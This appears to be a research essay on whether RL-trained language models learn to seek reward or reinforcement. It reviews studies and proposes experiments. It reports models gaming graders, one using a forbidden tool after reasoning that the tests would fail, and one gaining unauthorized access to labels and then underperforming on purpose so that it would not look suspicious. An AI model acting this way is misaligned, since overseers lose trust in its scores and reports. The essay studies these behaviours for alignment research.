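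The coding-style tests also don't show that a model is a reward optimizer as Turner defines it. A program with loops can do the task as well as one with comprehensions, so the model never has to give up the task to get the reward. A late o3 checkpoint came closer. It was asked for an odd number, along with stray text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and it answered 4. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it shows that such behavior occurs but not how often.

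### The Olmo replication

A replication on the open model Olmo 3 did not find the effect (vigji, December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). The project, done for the ARENA 9.0 course, used checkpoints that Olmo's developers published from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program can check the answers. As in the o3 study, models at the two stages learned opposing claims about what the grader and other parties wanted. Reinforcement learning did not make Olmo side with its grader more.

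Differences in training could explain this. o3 was one of the most capable models of its time, and OpenAI had probably trained it with much more reinforcement learning than Olmo received. If the tendency appears only after long training on varied tasks, or only in models that understand their own situation well, Olmo may not have reached that point.

The researchers at OpenAI also fine-tuned differently, updating all of o3's parameters, while the Olmo project trained adapters, which are small sets of added parameters. Using adapters can't alone explain the missing effect, because Højmark and colleagues also used them on gpt-oss-120b and found large gaps. But they had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the measurement became reliable. They warn that if a new model shows no effect, it may be unclear whether the model doesn't seek reward or the documents failed to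 change its behavior.

Models can vary widely even when trained with the same recipe. Before any training in reward hacking, Kimi's gap on comprehensions was only 2 points, compared with 33 for gpt-oss-120b. Some of that difference may come from the documents, which described OpenAI's grader and leadership and so were less relevant to a Chinese company's model.

The replication is therefore evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning with checkable answers makes a model noticeably more reward-seeking. It is much weaker evidence about training on the scale of o3. It also has the same limit as the original design, because a positive result would not have shown whether Olmo cared about its score or its update weight.

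### Scores and graders in the models' own reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning could in principle reveal which quantity they track. In the o3 transcripts that Højmark and colleagues quote, the models refer to graders, tests and scores. One late checkpoint considers honestly reporting that it can't finish the task, then writes, "Would grader mark that as a pass?" It concludes that the tests would fail, writes that it won't use the forbidden tool, and then uses it. Another considers that it may be in training, but it explains its choice of quotation marks by saying that graders reward that style. None of the quoted passages mentions advantages, normalization or the size of an update.

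On evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, early and late o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, and 39% to 42% ended in an action aimed at the grader. The models therefore sometimes took such actions without mentioning the grader. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's tests of its models' internal activity. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training.

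The experiment on Fable 5 is stronger evidence than a transcript because it changed something inside the model and measured the result. But it concerns a representation of the grader, which a reinforcement-seeker would also need, since it has to predict its score before it can predict its update weight.

In one of Anthropic's cases, a version of Claude Mythos got unauthorized access to the correct labels for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution than it could have, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model's stated concern was that someone would investigate, so the case only superficially resembles the filters that discard high scores. Several aims could lead to that concern. A reward-seeker might expect to lose the reward after an investigation, and an influence-seeker might expect to be retrained.

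The lack of references to update weights is only weak evidence that models don't seek reinforcement. Mallen points out that a model can act as though it wants return without working out how to maximize it each time, because training can turn the results of such reasoning into habits. One such habit, described in the previous section, is making overconfident predictions, which GRPO taught models to do even though this lowered their expected reward. But the transcripts suggest that when o3 reasoned explicitly about its incentives, it thought about the grader's verdict.

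### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Meinke, who supervised the o3 study, offers a possible explanation for its trend in *Physics of RL*. His toy model divides attempts into those in which the AI reasons about what will earn reward and those in which it relies on skills specific to the task. Let p be the share of attempts with reasoning about reward, a the average reward on those attempts, and b the average reward on the rest. Expected reward is then

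p·a + (1 − p)·b

If training follows the slope of this expression with respect to the log odds of p, which are log(p/(1 − p)), those log odds rise at a rate proportional to

p(1 − p)(a − b)

Reasoning about reward spreads when it earns more reward than the specific skills do, but slowly at first, because the model rarely practices it. Meanwhile, the specific skills improve. If they come to earn as much reward before reasoning about reward has become common, it stops spreading.

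In Meinke's model, reasoning about reward can outcompete task-specific skills on a single task in two ways. It can start with an advantage that those skills are slow to overcome, or it can start equal to them and improve faster. Training on more tasks favors reasoning about reward if the habit carries over from one task to another. For example, asking what a grader will check may help with both sorting a list and writing a database query, while knowing how to sort a list helps little with writing the query.

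In a simplified calculation, training on more tasks could make up for a low starting p. The total push is the learning rate times a − b, added up over training. Raising p to 50% takes a push of 13 if it starts at 10%, 108 if it starts at 1%, and 1,013 if it starts at 0.1%. If each task supplies a push of 20 before its specific skills catch up, and every push carries over fully to the other tasks, then reaching 50% takes one task from 10%, six from 1%, and 51 from 0.1%.

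Meinke found a similar pattern in the full model. The number of tasks needed for reward-seeking to win, plotted against the starting rate on logarithmic scales, forms a nearly straight line. The pattern also held in simulations where tasks differed, provided that reasoning about reward helped on average and carried over at least as well as specific skills did.

The result depends largely on these conditions. Readers of the post objected that the model leaves out the drawbacks of extra reasoning, and that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks without being a form of reward-seeking. Varied training may therefore favor many kinds of general skill. Meinke treats the model as a source of hypotheses and proposes to test it on small language models where researchers can measure each quantity.

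The toy model does not separate reward-seeking from reinforcement-seeking. Meinke said in a reply to a reader that it leaves open whether an AI thinks about what the grader wants, what will update its parameters or a number stored in memory. To separate the two, the model would need one kind of attempt in which the AI reasons about scores and another in which it reasons about update weights. The second kind would have an advantage only on tasks where the two lead to different best answers. This is rare on ordinary pass/fail tasks, so reasoning about the training algorithm would take effort and bring no added benefit. Mallen's argument that unused reasoning fades would then apply to reinforcement-seekers as well as to schemers.

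Apollo Research extended this work in December 2026 with Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework by van der Weij and colleagues. Like the Price equation, which Soubki and colleagues applied to GRPO, it describes how traits become more or less common during training. It is meant to measure which training pressures cause the change, so that developers can act on the cause of a bad trait. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models.

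Such a measurement could show that some pressure favors reasoning about graders. To show that the pressure favors reinforcement-seeking in particular, researchers would also need a way to tell in which attempts the model is aiming at the update weight.

### Experiments that could separate the aims

Højmark and colleagues' method could address the question if its documents described the training algorithm. One copy of a model would learn that the trainer reinforces only the best of eight attempts. Another would learn that the trainer subtracts the group's average, so that every point of reward counts equally. Both would learn the same facts about the grader and what the developers want.

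Each copy would then choose, as in the previous section's gamble, between a simple program that is sure to score 0.6 and an ambitious one that has a 30% chance of a perfect score and otherwise scores zero. A reward-seeker would choose the simple program under both rules. A reinforcement-seeker would choose it only under the averaging rule, because a score of 0.6 would rarely be the best of eight. A model that wanted to please its developers would have no reason to change its choice with the rule, unless it took the best-of-eight rule as a sign that they like ambitious programs.

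Another experiment could offer a score with no training step after it. A reward-seeker would still pursue the score, while a reinforcement-seeker would have no reason to. The o3 tests already met this condition, since nobody trained the model on its answers, but the model could not be sure of that. Mallen expects that some fitness-seekers would act as if they were in training however strong the evidence against it, because models that stop doing so whenever they believe they are unobserved do worse when that belief is wrong. A reinforcement-seeker of this kind would still pursue the score, so researchers would mistake it for a reward-seeker.
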